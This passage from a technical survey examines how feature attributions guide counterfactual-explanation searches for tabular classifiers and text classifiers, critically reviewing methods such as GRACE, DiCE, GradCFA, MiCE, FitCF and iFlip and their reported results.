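A search can also change fewer features without using attributions. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods rely on penalties like the sum of absolute changes. Their own method uses a stricter penalty that comes closer to counting the changed features, and it needs no attribution. An attribution can add a firm limit on the number of features changed, or information from further away than the slope at the input.

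### A hard mask

A hard mask fixes in advance which features may change. Le, Wang and Lee (2019), in *GRACE*, apply one to neural networks trained on tables:

1. Estimate which other class has the nearest boundary, and use it as the contrast class.
2. Rank the features by their gradient for that class.
3. Drop features that mostly repeat a higher-ranked one. In a spam filter, for example, the frequency of "!!!" adds little to the frequency of "!".
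4. Move only the top feature towards the estimated boundary, keeping its value within the range of the data.
5. If the class hasn't flipped, start again with the top two features, and so on up to five.

On eleven datasets the flip rate averaged about 80%. The edits were small. On the two largest tables, with 216 and 166 features, the search changed fewer than three features on average, while the nearest training example from another class differed in 204 and 148 respectively. Le and colleagues also tried ranking the features with a simple model fitted around each input. The search needed fewer features with the gradient ranking than with this one on seven datasets, and more on four. They didn't test a random ranking, so the results show that changing a few features is often enough, but not how much the gradient helped find them.

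A hard mask fails when it leaves out a feature that the flip needs. Consider this classifier:

f = max(x₁, x₂), positive if f is at least 0.5

At the input (1.01, 1.00), the gradient is (1, 0), so a mask of one feature contains only x₁. But even lowering x₁ to zero only reduces f to 1.00, which doesn't change the class. Integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the baseline has the same problem. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always slightly larger than x₂, so x₁ scores 1.01 and x₂ scores 0. This happens even though the baseline is in the contrast class and the scores correctly sum to the difference in f between the input and the baseline.

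Extrapolating from the slope also gives a distance of only 0.51 to the boundary. Pal and colleagues prove that such an estimate is exact if the whole step stays within one linear region of the network, but this step leaves its region after 0.01, where the slope changes.

Le and colleagues' search would recover by adding a second feature. But if 50 other features also had a slope of zero, x₂ would rank no higher than any of them. The sign of this failure is that the class stays the same even with every masked feature at its limit. On a breast-cancer table with 30 features, their search changed an average of 4.5 features and was allowed at most five, so it probably reached the five-feature maximum often.

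### A weighted penalty

A softer option is to let every feature change but charge more for those with low scores:

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ θⱼ · |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / MADⱼ, with a large θⱼ for a low-scoring feature

Credit risk is the usual test case. Mc Grath and colleagues tested two kinds of weights on home-equity loan applications with 22 features. The first favours features that differ strongly between accepted and rejected applications, and the second favours features that differ between the applicant and similar applicants who were accepted. The table shows the number of features changed, averaged over 5,000 applications.

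| Classifier | No weights | Importance weights | Neighbour weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

The importance weights cut the edits by 19–20% for the two linear classifiers but by only 6% for the neural network. The choice of classifier mattered far more than the weights. Neither kind of weight comes from a gradient, and the optimiser didn't use gradients, so these results are only indirect evidence about gradient-based attribution. In *Sparse Counterfactual Explanation for Financial Predictions*, Reddy, Chen and Hajimirsadeghi also add importance weights to the objective and report better counterfactuals for credit risk.

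Gradient saliency is a poor source of weights for this objective because the search would use the same information twice. If θⱼ is 1 divided by the scaled slope, whether a feature moves depends on its squared slope instead of its slope. Squaring widens income's lead over the address from 2 against 1.5 to 4 against 2.25, but the order stays the same. Scores that use more than the local slope, such as integrated gradients, can change the order.

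A weighted penalty tends to fail by producing implausible values. Changes to high-scoring features are penalized less, so the search may push one of them to an extreme when moderate changes to several others would have been more realistic. The search can also fail to flip the class if λ is too small to outweigh the penalty on a heavily penalized feature that has to change.

Some software uses weights with the opposite sign. tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.latent_cf*, which implements a method for time series, has an optional setting that penalizes changes to the *important* parts of the series more heavily, which protects the parts that the classifier responds to. In the per-input version of this setting, changes to the least important quarter carry no penalty. Because "importance-weighted" can mean either direction, readers should check which one a paper uses.

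### Greedy search

A greedy search changes one feature, recomputes the gradient and chooses again. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, adapted this from a method for fooling classifiers. Each step moves the feature with the largest loss gradient by a fixed amount δ, and a cap limits how many times any one feature can move. (Their pseudocode adds the sign of the loss gradient. A step that is meant to lower the loss has to subtract it.)

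Recomputing solves the max example. With δ = 0.1, the first step lowers x₁ to 0.91. x₂ is now larger, so the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the second step lowers x₂ to 0.90. The search alternates between the two features and flips the class after twelve steps, at (0.41, 0.40). A cap of five moves per feature would have stopped it at (0.51, 0.50), two steps before the flip.

The version below adds a binary search for a smaller mask and a final pass that undoes unneeded changes. As before, m is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the contrast class, and scale[i] is the spread of feature i.

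```
greedy(x, allowed):
    z = x
    repeat up to N times:
        if class(z) == contrast: return z
        g = gradient of m at z
        movable = allowed features that can still move
                  in the direction that lowers m
        if g is zero on all of movable: return none
        i = the movable feature with the largest |g[i]| * scale[i]
        z[i] = clip(z[i] - step * scale[i] * sign(g[i]))
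    if class(z) == contrast: return z
    return none

find(x):
    best = greedy(x, all features that may change)
    if best is none: return none
    order = the features changed in best, first changed first

    # binary search over mask size
    low = 1; high = length(order)
    while low < high:
        k = floor((low + high) / 2)
        z = greedy(x, first k features in order)
        if z is none: low = k + 1
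        else: best = z; high = k

    # undo unneeded changes
    for each changed feature i, smallest scaled change first:
        z = best, but with z[i] = x[i]
        if class(z) == contrast: best = z
    for each numeric feature i that is still changed:
        move best[i] back towards x[i] by bisection,
        keeping the contrast class
    return best
```

The binary search uses the order in which the first run changed the features, because the gradient at the original input would have left out x₂ in the max example. In that example, the search first tries changing x₁ alone, which doesn't flip the decision, so it keeps both features. Restoring either feature would undo the flip, so the final pass keeps both changes but shrinks them until the two values are just below 0.5.

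The algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest edit. Binary search assumes that a larger mask never does worse, which isn't always true of a greedy search. The final pass tests one feature at a time, so it can miss two features that could be restored together but not separately.

Attributions can also help decide which edits to remove from a finished counterfactual. *Joint Distribution–Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2026) describes COLA, which uses Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, to prune counterfactuals made by other methods. Across four datasets, twelve models and five counterfactual generators, it kept the intended effect with 26–45% of the original edits.

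Greedy search still fails in flat regions. In the saturated example from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.2·x₂ at (2, 1), it lowers x₂ to zero and then stops without flipping the class, because the output has zero slope in x₁. DASH, the search by Pal and colleagues, also tries large changes to single features, including moves to both ends of the permitted range. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output to 0 and flips the class in one step. Each trial requires a run of the classifier, but DASH runs many trials together.

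Schut and colleagues keep editing the input until the classifier is confident in the contrast class, to avoid borderline cases. On tables of tumour measurements and Boston house prices, their edits were about twice as large as those of the original attack. But the edited inputs scored better on a measure of realism that compares how well two networks, one trained on each class, reconstruct them.

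### Fixed features, categories and scales

Some features can't change, such as a person's place of birth, and others can change in only one direction, such as age. The search should remove the fixed features before it ranks the rest. Otherwise, a mask of three features might contain only ones that nobody can alter. The search should also apply the limits on the remaining features at every step, because correcting the values only at the end may undo the flip.

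Categories need different treatment. Software usually stores a category as a group of columns, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others, so a gradient step can produce a value such as 0.3 of "married". Chapman-Rounds and colleagues train a network to propose changes by outputting a probability for each category. The network then draws from these probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax function, a smooth approximation to picking one category at random that lets gradients pass through. DASH tries each permitted category and runs the classifier. The greedy search can first use the gradient to rank the switches, because the estimated effect on m of replacing category *a* with category *b* is the slope for *b* minus the slope for *a*.

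The scale used for each feature in the distance also needs checking. Dividing by the feature's range is common, but a single outlier can distort it. If the highest income in the data is £10 million, a rise of £15,000 is only 0.15% of the range and adds almost nothing to the distance. The median absolute deviation is robust to outliers, but it is zero when more than half the values are identical, as often happens with columns such as capital gains. The analyst then has to use another scale.

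### Several counterfactuals at once

DiCE, a software library, searches for several counterfactuals at once by adding a reward for diversity to the prediction loss and the distance penalty. The reward is the determinant of a matrix with entries 1/(1 + distance), one for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals this is

1 − 1/(1 + distance)²

It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3.

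In an example from the library's documentation, a classifier predicts a high income for a 50-year-old man who works 40 hours a week. Of the four counterfactuals for a low income, one changes his age to 23 and another to 17. Both ages occur in the data, but he can't become younger. To exclude such results, the user can set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may vary.

DiCE can also turn a set of counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes. For another person in the same data, six of ten counterfactuals changed the type of employer and six changed the education level, so both features scored 0.6. These scores need no gradient, but they depend on the penalties and permitted ranges.

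### GradCFA

GradCFA computes attributions during the search instead of using them to start it. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, minimise a weighted sum of six terms:

- a prediction loss
- the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations
- the share of features that change by more than a set amount
- the average distance to the nearest real examples
- one minus DiCE's diversity score
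- a penalty if the columns of a category don't add up to 1

If the total is still too high when the search settles, GradCFA adds random noise to the changed features and continues. Two of the terms constrain the search less than they appear to. The share of changed features moves in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and, as written, the term gives gradient descent no direction. The requirement that a categorical feature's columns add up to 1 can be met by values of 0.5 and 0.5, which don't represent any category.

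Sanderson and colleagues tested the method on credit approvals (690 people, 14 features), obesity levels (2,111 people, 16 features, seven classes) and fetal health (2,126 recordings, 32 features, three classes). They used only the credit data to compare it with other methods, including CARE, which uses a genetic algorithm.

| Measure | GradCFA | Wachter and colleagues | DiCE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
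| Average scaled change (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Share of features changed (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Distance from real data (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the contrast class (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

GradCFA has the best overall average, but the comparison favours it. Its objective includes all of these measures, while Wachter and colleagues optimised only for the class and the distance. Sanderson and colleagues also chose GradCFA's settings using results on the test data. Their last measure is a probability, not a flip rate.

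Some of the published counterfactuals are odd or impossible. All five counterfactuals for a refused credit applicant add a previous default and raise the debt. A person of 1.75 m has to lose height as well as weight to leave the overweight class. In the fetal data, one counterfactual has a minimum heart rate of 151 and a maximum of 144. A low average distance from real data evidently doesn't rule out such counterfactuals.

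To get an attribution, GradCFA records the gradient of the classifier's output at each of the *T* steps of the search, averages the gradients and takes the size of the result:

attributionᵢ = ‖(1/T) Σₜ ∂f(x′ₜ)/∂x′ᵢ,ₜ‖

Averaging the gradients along the search can find features that the gradient at the input misses. In the max example, six of the greedy search's twelve gradients point to x₁ and six to x₂, so the average is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). But the scores depend on several choices unrelated to the classifier.

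The scores are raw slopes, so they depend on each feature's units. Sanderson and colleagues divide numeric features by their standard deviation but leave categories coded as 0 or 1. The score for income is then a slope per standard deviation, while the score for employment status is a slope per complete switch from 0 to 1, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Averaging the gradients along the search path gives every step equal weight, however short. If the search spends 900 of 1,000 steps near its end point, the average mostly describes that end point. Changing the learning rate or the diversity weight changes the path and can change the scores. Gradients of opposite sign also cancel, so a feature that first raises and then lowers the output can score zero.

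GradCFA starts from random values rather than the applicant's own, so the first gradient in the average is the same for every applicant who gets the same random numbers. In the max example, if the distance penalty is too weak to matter, a search that starts at (0.2, 1.5) only lowers x₂ and gives the attribution (0, 1). A search that starts at (1.5, 0.2) gives (1, 0).

Sanderson and colleagues provide some support for the scores. The top-ranked feature matched SHAP's on all three datasets. When they held it fixed in the credit data, the probability of the contrast class fell from 0.78 to 0.37, while fixing the lowest-ranked feature, debt, left it at 0.77. This suggests the ranking is right for the highest- and lowest-ranked features. But they show only one example of the scores per dataset and don't report how the scores vary between random starts. A user should start the search at the original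 input, or repeat it from many starts and report the spread.

### Recognising a failed search

Pal and colleagues tested DASH and nine other search methods on 9,000 cases from four credit, income and criminal-justice datasets, with rules about which features could change. One baseline, which follows the gradient and then bisects back towards the input, flipped the class within the rules in 93.6% of cases. But its edit was within 5% of the length of the shortest one found by any method in only 41.1% of cases, compared with 94.6% for DASH. FAB and DeepFool, two methods designed for fooling classifiers, mostly reached the other class by breaking the rules.

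On gene-expression data, however, the gradient-and-bisection baseline beat DASH on two of the three distances. The benchmark measures how short the edits are but not how plausible they are.

| What the result looks like | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No flip, and every masked feature is at its limit | The mask leaves out a feature that the flip needs | Search without the mask; if that works, enlarge the mask |
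| No flip, and all remaining slopes are zero | Saturation | Large moves in single features |
| No flip, but the score is just short of the boundary | λ or the cap on moves is too low, or y′ is on the boundary | Raise λ or the cap, or aim beyond the boundary |
| A flip through an extreme or impossible value | Missing limits, or weights that make one feature too cheap | Permitted ranges and directions; weaker weights |
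| A flip through many tiny changes | A squared distance, or no limit on the number of features | A smaller mask and the final pass |

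## Editing text

A search over tabular data can raise an income by £100 and run the classifier again, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A short step along the gradient in embedding space normally lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Most methods for text therefore use attribution only to choose which words to change, and use a language model to write the replacements.

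### MiCE

Ross and colleagues built their method, MiCE, around an editor that fills gaps. The editor is T5-base, a fairly small language model that originally learned by restoring missing pieces of text. Stage 1 of MiCE trains it further on the texts that the classifier learned from:

1. Score each token by the L1 norm of the gradient of the label's logit.
2. Blank out the tokens with the highest scores. The share varies at random between 20% and 55%.
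3. Put the label in front of the text and train the editor to restore the missing tokens.

Blanking out the words that matter to the classifier teaches the editor to choose words that fit the label. For "I loved the movie", the editor might receive "positive: I ___ the movie" and learn to write "loved". If "the" were blanked out instead, the editor could fill the gap correctly without using the label.

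Stage 2 uses the trained editor to search for a counterfactual:

1. Put the contrast class in front of the text instead, as in "negative: I ___ the movie". Ross and colleagues used the class with the second-highest probability.
2. Blank out some of the highest-scoring tokens, sample 15 ways of filling the gaps, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Repeat this for four mask sizes between 0% and 55%, chosen by binary search. Halving the range each time would mean starting at 27.5%, then trying about 14% after a flip or 41% after a failure.
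4. If nothing has reached the contrast class, keep the three candidates that came closest and edit those, for up to three rounds in all. Keeping several candidates in this way is called beam search.

The first round produces 4 × 15 = 60 candidates and each later round 180, so a difficult text can take 420 runs of the editor and the classifier. The gradients take at most seven backward passes, a small part of the total computation.

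The method has some practical weaknesses. The score comes from a single logit, so a component that all the logits share can distort it. T5's output tends to break down after the 28th gap, probably because its original training left out only 15% of the text. The search also doesn't check whether part of the edit would have been enough, though it could do so by adding the final pass from the previous section, which undoes changes one at a time.

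A text can also have many different counterfactuals. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits of 76 film reviews with people's edits of the same reviews. The edits were similar in size (0.149 for people and 0.179 for MiCE), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The people were trying to change what the review meant, whereas MiCE only had to change the classifier's prediction, and a new numerical rating was sometimes enough.

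### Gradient masks against random masks

Ross and colleagues also trained editors on randomly chosen gaps. The classifiers they explained were versions of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. They sorted IMDB film reviews by sentiment, sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and answered multiple-choice questions about the passages in RACE, a set of English exams. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the average edit size.

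| Training of the editor | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps chosen by gradient | 100%, 0.173 | 99.2%, 0.261 | 91.5%, 0.331 |
| Gaps chosen at random | 100%, 0.257 | 96.8%, 0.378 | 79.9%, 0.440 |
| No further training | 99.5%, 0.360 | 94.1%, 0.418 | not tested |

Using the gradient made no difference to the flip rate on IMDB, because a search with so many attempts nearly always succeeds. But it made the edits a third smaller, with about 35 changed words instead of 51 in a 200-word review. On RACE, the hardest task, it also raised the flip rate by almost 12 percentage points.

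The cause of the improvement is less clear. Ross and colleagues describe the random variant as a change to Stage 1 and don't specify whether Stage 2 also chose its gaps at random. If Stage 2 still used the gradient, both editors worked on high-scoring words, and the comparison measures how much the gradient helps to train an editor. If both stages chose gaps at random, the result also includes the benefit of using the gradient to choose where to edit. Either way, the experiment doesn't show how much a gradient mask helps when the editor stays the same.

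Another of their tests suggests that the training accounts for much of it. On IMDB, they removed the labels from one or both stages and kept the gradient masks:

| Labels in training | Labels in the search | Edit size |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.369 |
| No | Yes | 0.362 |
| Yes | No | 0.327 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.173 |

Removing the labels more than doubled the size of the edits, a bigger effect than random masking had. Training on random masks may have enlarged the edits for a similar reason, since many of the masked words would be ones like "the", which teach the editor little about the label. This is an inference, but it fits the result for the editor with no further training, which made larger edits than the editor trained on random masks even though it presumably still had gradient masks in Stage 2.

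### TIGTEC

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, replace important words one at a time. A BERT-type model proposes likely words for the gap, and each candidate text gets a cost:

cost = −(p(contrast class) − α · distance)

The distance measures how much the new text differs in meaning from the original, and α sets its weight. The search continues from the candidate with the lowest objective value, and can return to one it passed over earlier. It accepts a counterfactual only if the contrast class's probability is at least a set margin above 1 divided by the number of classes. With two classes and a margin of 0.2, the probability must be at least 0.7.

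TIGTEC takes its importance scores from SHAP or from the classifier's attention weights. Gradient scores would fit into the same search, but TIGTEC provides no evidence about them. The user can compute the scores once or recompute them after each replacement, an option that is useful for any greedy search over text. Recomputing takes little compute with attention weights but a lot with SHAP.

### Important words in a prompt

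Nguyen and colleagues tested whether listing the words that influence the classifier also helps a large language model that has no special training. In their method, CGG, the prompt contains a worked example, the text, its current and desired labels, and the top 25% of words by gradient. They compared CGG with the same prompt without the word lists. They also tried a method that needs no attribution, which has the editor write several drafts, runs the classifier on all of them, and keeps the draft that flips the class with the smallest edit.

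The classifiers being explained were BERT models for IMDB and for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The SNLI classifier predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When the classifier selected among drafts, the editor generated five per IMDB review and ten per SNLI pair. The table gives flip rates.

| Data | Editor | No word list | Gradient word list | Selection, no word list | Selection and word list |
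|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| IMDB | GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The word list helped on IMDB, mostly for the weakest editor, but on SNLI it lowered the flip rate for all three editors. Selecting from ten drafts did much better, though the comparison is unequal because generating ten drafts takes ten times as much computation as generating one. With selection, Llama-3.1 came within a percentage point of MiCE's flip rate of 0.85 on SNLI, and its edits were smaller.

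The word list also seems to make drafts fail together. All ten guided Llama-3.1 drafts failed for 27% of the SNLI pairs, which would almost never happen if each draft had an independent 40% chance of flipping a pair. Without guidance, all ten failed for 16%. The difference is probably because the list pushes every draft towards the same few words, so sampling more drafts adds less variety.

The editors did follow the list, changing between 70% and 75% of the listed words on SNLI, up from between 0% and 40%. But for Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, drafts that changed at least half of the listed words flipped the class less often than the other drafts. In one failed case, the first sentence described a man standing outside a laundromat and the second said that a man was standing. The editor changed "standing" to "stands", which left the implication intact. In a successful case, the first sentence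 described a man on a cliff overlooking the mountains and the second said he could see mountains. The editor broke the implication by changing "mountains" to "ocean" in the first sentence.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. The editor may choose a poor replacement, or the words that support the current label may not be the ones to change to get another label. The second reason is plausible for SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, and a new detail can matter more than any existing word.

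They also tried SHAP instead of the gradient and concluded that it performed similarly. It did on IMDB, but on SNLI the flip rates were 11 or 12 percentage points lower with SHAP for all three editors. So the gradient was the better source of words on SNLI, although using no list worked even better.

### A classifier with reversed labels

To test how much the editors depend on their own knowledge of positive reviews, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on IMDB reviews with the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped. It got 17% of the normal test reviews right.

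This test is hard because the editor has to go against the ordinary meaning of the labels. For example, the reversed classifier calls a glowing review "negative", so the editor has to make the review harsher to get the label "positive". An editor that follows the ordinary meaning of "positive" will add praise, which will make the classifier more confident in "negative". Nguyen and colleagues included a worked example with the reversed labels in the editors' prompt.

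| Editor | Gradient word list | Selection, no word list | Selection and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

With the word list, Llama-3.1's flip rate fell from 0.94 for the accurate classifier to 0.28. It still changed 47% of the listed words, so it often edited in the right places but in the wrong direction. Nguyen and colleagues gave the editors only the words, not the direction in which to change them. An analyst could also use the gradient to rank a few candidate replacements and put those in the prompt.

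The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the reversed classifier was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than BERT. A comparison with a logistic regression with correct labels would have shown how much of the fall came from the reversal. The test also has no result for a single draft without a word list. Selection's 0.76 could come from a modest success rate per draft, since five independent drafts that each flip the class 25% of the time would reach the same figure.

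Even so, a fall of this size is hard to explain if the editors were mainly responding to the classifier. Any draft that flips the class is a genuine counterfactual, whatever the editor knew. But the editor decides which drafts the classifier sees, so they may never include a shortcut that makes no sense to a reader. One simple check is to report the flip rate separately for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because there the editor's knowledge and the classifier's behaviour disagree.

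### FitCF and the link with faithfulness

Wang and colleagues proposed two methods that combine word lists with prompting. ZeroCF simply puts the most important words in the prompt, without a worked example. FitCF uses ZeroCF to make its own examples:

1. Group the texts in the dataset by meaning and take the most typical ones from each group.
2. Edit these with ZeroCF.
3. Keep the edits that change BERT's prediction, and fill any shortage with further texts from the groups.
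4. Put the resulting pairs in the prompt, together with the important words of the new text. Wang and colleagues used ten pairs for AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, and eight for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

They tested four attribution methods with three editors: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Flip rates on SST2 were mostly near the maximum, so AG News is more informative. With Qwen2.5-72B, they also removed the important words. The table below includes comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score that measures how far the prediction falls when the top words are deleted (higher is better).

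| Source of the words | Comprehensiveness | Flip rate | Edit size | Flip rate without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.12 | 77% | 0.99 | 41.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 42% | 0.33 | 37.5% |
| LIME | 0.53 | 45% | 0.35 | 40.7% |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 39% | 0.34 | 37.0% |

For three of the four methods, the words added only two to five percentage points. Differences this small could be due to chance. If Wang and colleagues removed the words everywhere, the last column contains four runs of the same procedure, with results ranging from 37.0% to 41.5%. Halving the number of worked examples had a far larger effect, reducing the flip rate to between 13.5% and 18%.

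Plain gradients are the exception, with a gain of 35 points. But the average edit with plain gradients was almost as long as the article itself, compared with about a third of its length for the other methods. The editor seems to have rewritten many articles instead of changing the listed words, and replacing a whole article is an easy way to change its topic.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more faithful attributions lead to better counterfactuals, but the evidence for this is weak. If it were generally true, an analyst could expect to improve the search by choosing a more faithful attribution method.

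Wang and colleagues took the attributions from BERT, but determined whether the class had flipped by showing the editor both texts and asking it whether their classes differed. Words that correctly explain BERT's decision can be irrelevant to Qwen's. The editors were also less accurate than BERT, which classified 93% of AG News articles correctly. Llama3-8B had the lowest accuracy of the three editors, at 72%, but reported the highest flip rates, above 93% with every attribution method. It may have been good at editing, or too ready to answer "yes".

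The correlation also rests on a ranking of only four methods. Wang and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On AG News, τ was 1 between counterfactual quality and sufficiency, a faithfulness score based on keeping only the top words. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so two rankings have a 1-in-24 chance of matching by accident. Three faithfulness scores and two datasets give six comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would match perfectly by accident about 22% of the time.

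Whether the pattern holds depends on what counts as quality. For Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, plain gradients were the least faithful method but had by far the highest flip rate. They look bad only if edit size counts heavily. Wang and colleagues treat quality as a combination of flip rate, edit size and fluency, so their finding doesn't mean that faithful attributions flip more predictions.

### iFlip and the random-word control

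Unlike the prompting studies described so far, *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares important words with random ones. In its method, iFlip, the editor writes a first draft without guidance, and the classifier being explained, a BERT model, checks it. If the draft fails, the editor receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or the editor's own written critique.

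They ran the control experiments with OLMo2-7B as the editor. On SNLI, they edited the first sentence (the premise) and the second (the hypothesis) in separate runs. The table shows some of the flip rates.

| Feedback | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Least important words, gradient × input | 96.8% | 75.8% | 59.3% | 76.0% |
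| Most important words, gradient × input | 97.6% | 77.3% | 62.4% | 78.2% |
| Least important words, AttnLRP | 98.0% | 77.6% | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| Most important words, AttnLRP | 97.8% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 81.0% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |

Random words worked at least as well as words that attribution methods ranked as important. Averaged over the four columns, random words flipped 80.0% of the predictions, compared with 78.9% for gradient × input, 78.8% for AttnLRP, 77.9% for SHAP and 74.8% for LIME. Most of iFlip's advantage over earlier methods came from repeated attempts. On AG News, CGG flipped 51.0% of predictions in a single attempt, while iFlip flipped 74.2% without any feedback.

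Wang, Wang and Feldhus report that using the most important words consistently works better than using the least important ones, with 1.09% more flips and 11.02% fewer edits on average. The reduction in edits is the more substantial benefit. "Consistently" is too strong for the flip rates. Across four attribution methods and four tasks, the most important words gave a higher flip rate in nine of the sixteen comparisons, a lower rate in six and the same rate in one. Gradient × input was the only method for which they gave a higher rate on all four tasks.

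The design also limits what these controls can detect. On IMDB, OLMo2 needed an average of only 0.13 rounds of revision, so most reviews flipped on the first draft, before the editor had received any feedback. On SNLI, the word lists are too long for the sentences, because iFlip lists ten words or 10% of the text, whichever is more. One premise has 12 words, so its ten most important and ten least important words have at least eight in common. All seven words of its hypothesis would be on both lists. Even if the lists draw on both sentences together, each contains more than half of the words.

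This leaves AG News as the only fair test of the four. Editing the most important words flipped an average of 76.8% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 75.7% for the least important words and 79.4% for random words. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test articles and a sampling error of roughly two percentage points for each rate, so the three results are hard to tell apart. The choice of words to edit could still have a small effect on the flip rate, but this experiment couldn't detect it.

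The same data can also be used to check the supposed link between faithfulness and quality. AttnLRP did best on Wang, Wang and Feldhus's faithfulness tests, but on AG News it ranked third of the four attribution methods by flip rate, behind SHAP and gradient × input.

They also tried taking the word list from a different classifier. With Llama-3.3-70B as the editor and RoBERTa as the explained classifier, SHAP words computed from BERT worked about as well as words computed from RoBERTa itself:

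| Source of the SHAP words | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, the explained classifier | 100% | 88.5% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| BERT | 100% | 90.5% | 67.7% | 83.1% |

This doesn't prove that the list is irrelevant, since the two classifiers may rely on similar words. But it means that success with a word list isn't evidence that the list captured anything specific to the explained classifier. The edits weren't very specific to that classifier either. When Llama-3.3-70B used gradient × input to edit SNLI premises and flip BERT's predictions, 58.0% of the edits flipped BERT's prediction and 66.6% flipped RoBERTa's, even though RoBERTa wasn't used to make the edits. This supports the conclusion from the reversed-label test that large editors mostly write text that fits the label's ordinary meaning.

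Stopping at the first flip mattered more than any other feature of iFlip. When the editor kept revising after a flip, it often changed the label back. On AG News with gradient × input, this lowered the flip rate from 77.3% to 55.9%.

### Models that edit their own inputs

One might expect an editor that relies on its own knowledge to work best when it is also the classifier. The September 2026 paper *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tests this with ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classifies a text, edits it to change its own answer, and classifies the edited text. The texts come from film reviews and a two-class version of SNLI.

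Model size mattered more than any other factor. Without extra guidance, the smallest models flipped between 3% and 53% of their own predictions, depending on the model family and the task, while the largest flipped between 82% and 94%. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also changed more of the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

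Requiring the model to list the important words first and edit only those had mixed effects on the flip rate, although the study's discussion concludes that it lowers the rate. This guided prompt produced a higher flip rate than the plain one in 11 of 20 comparisons. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate on film reviews from 65% to 81%, but lowered the rate on both tasks for every Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. The guided edits were usually smaller, which may explain the drop. A strong model can probably find an edit that changes the classifier's decision without help, and the restriction then rules out some of its options.

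These word lists come from the model's own explanation of its decision, not from a gradient. The study therefore shows the effect of prompting the editor to change only certain words, but not whether an attribution would identify better words.

### Why guidance mattered more for MiCE

The studies used different models and used the scores in different ways:

| Method | Model whose predictions should flip | Editor | Use of the scores |
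|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | RoBERTa-large | T5-base, trained for the task | Gaps that the editor must fill |
| TIGTEC | Text classifiers, including transformers | BERT-type model | Order in which to replace words |
| CGG | BERT; logistic regression in the reversed-label test | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Suggestions in the prompt |
| ZeroCF and FitCF | The editor (the scores come from BERT) | Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B | Suggestions in the prompt |
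| iFlip | BERT and RoBERTa | OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B | Suggestions after a failed draft |
| Self-explanation | The editor | Ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models | The model's own word list; no attribution |

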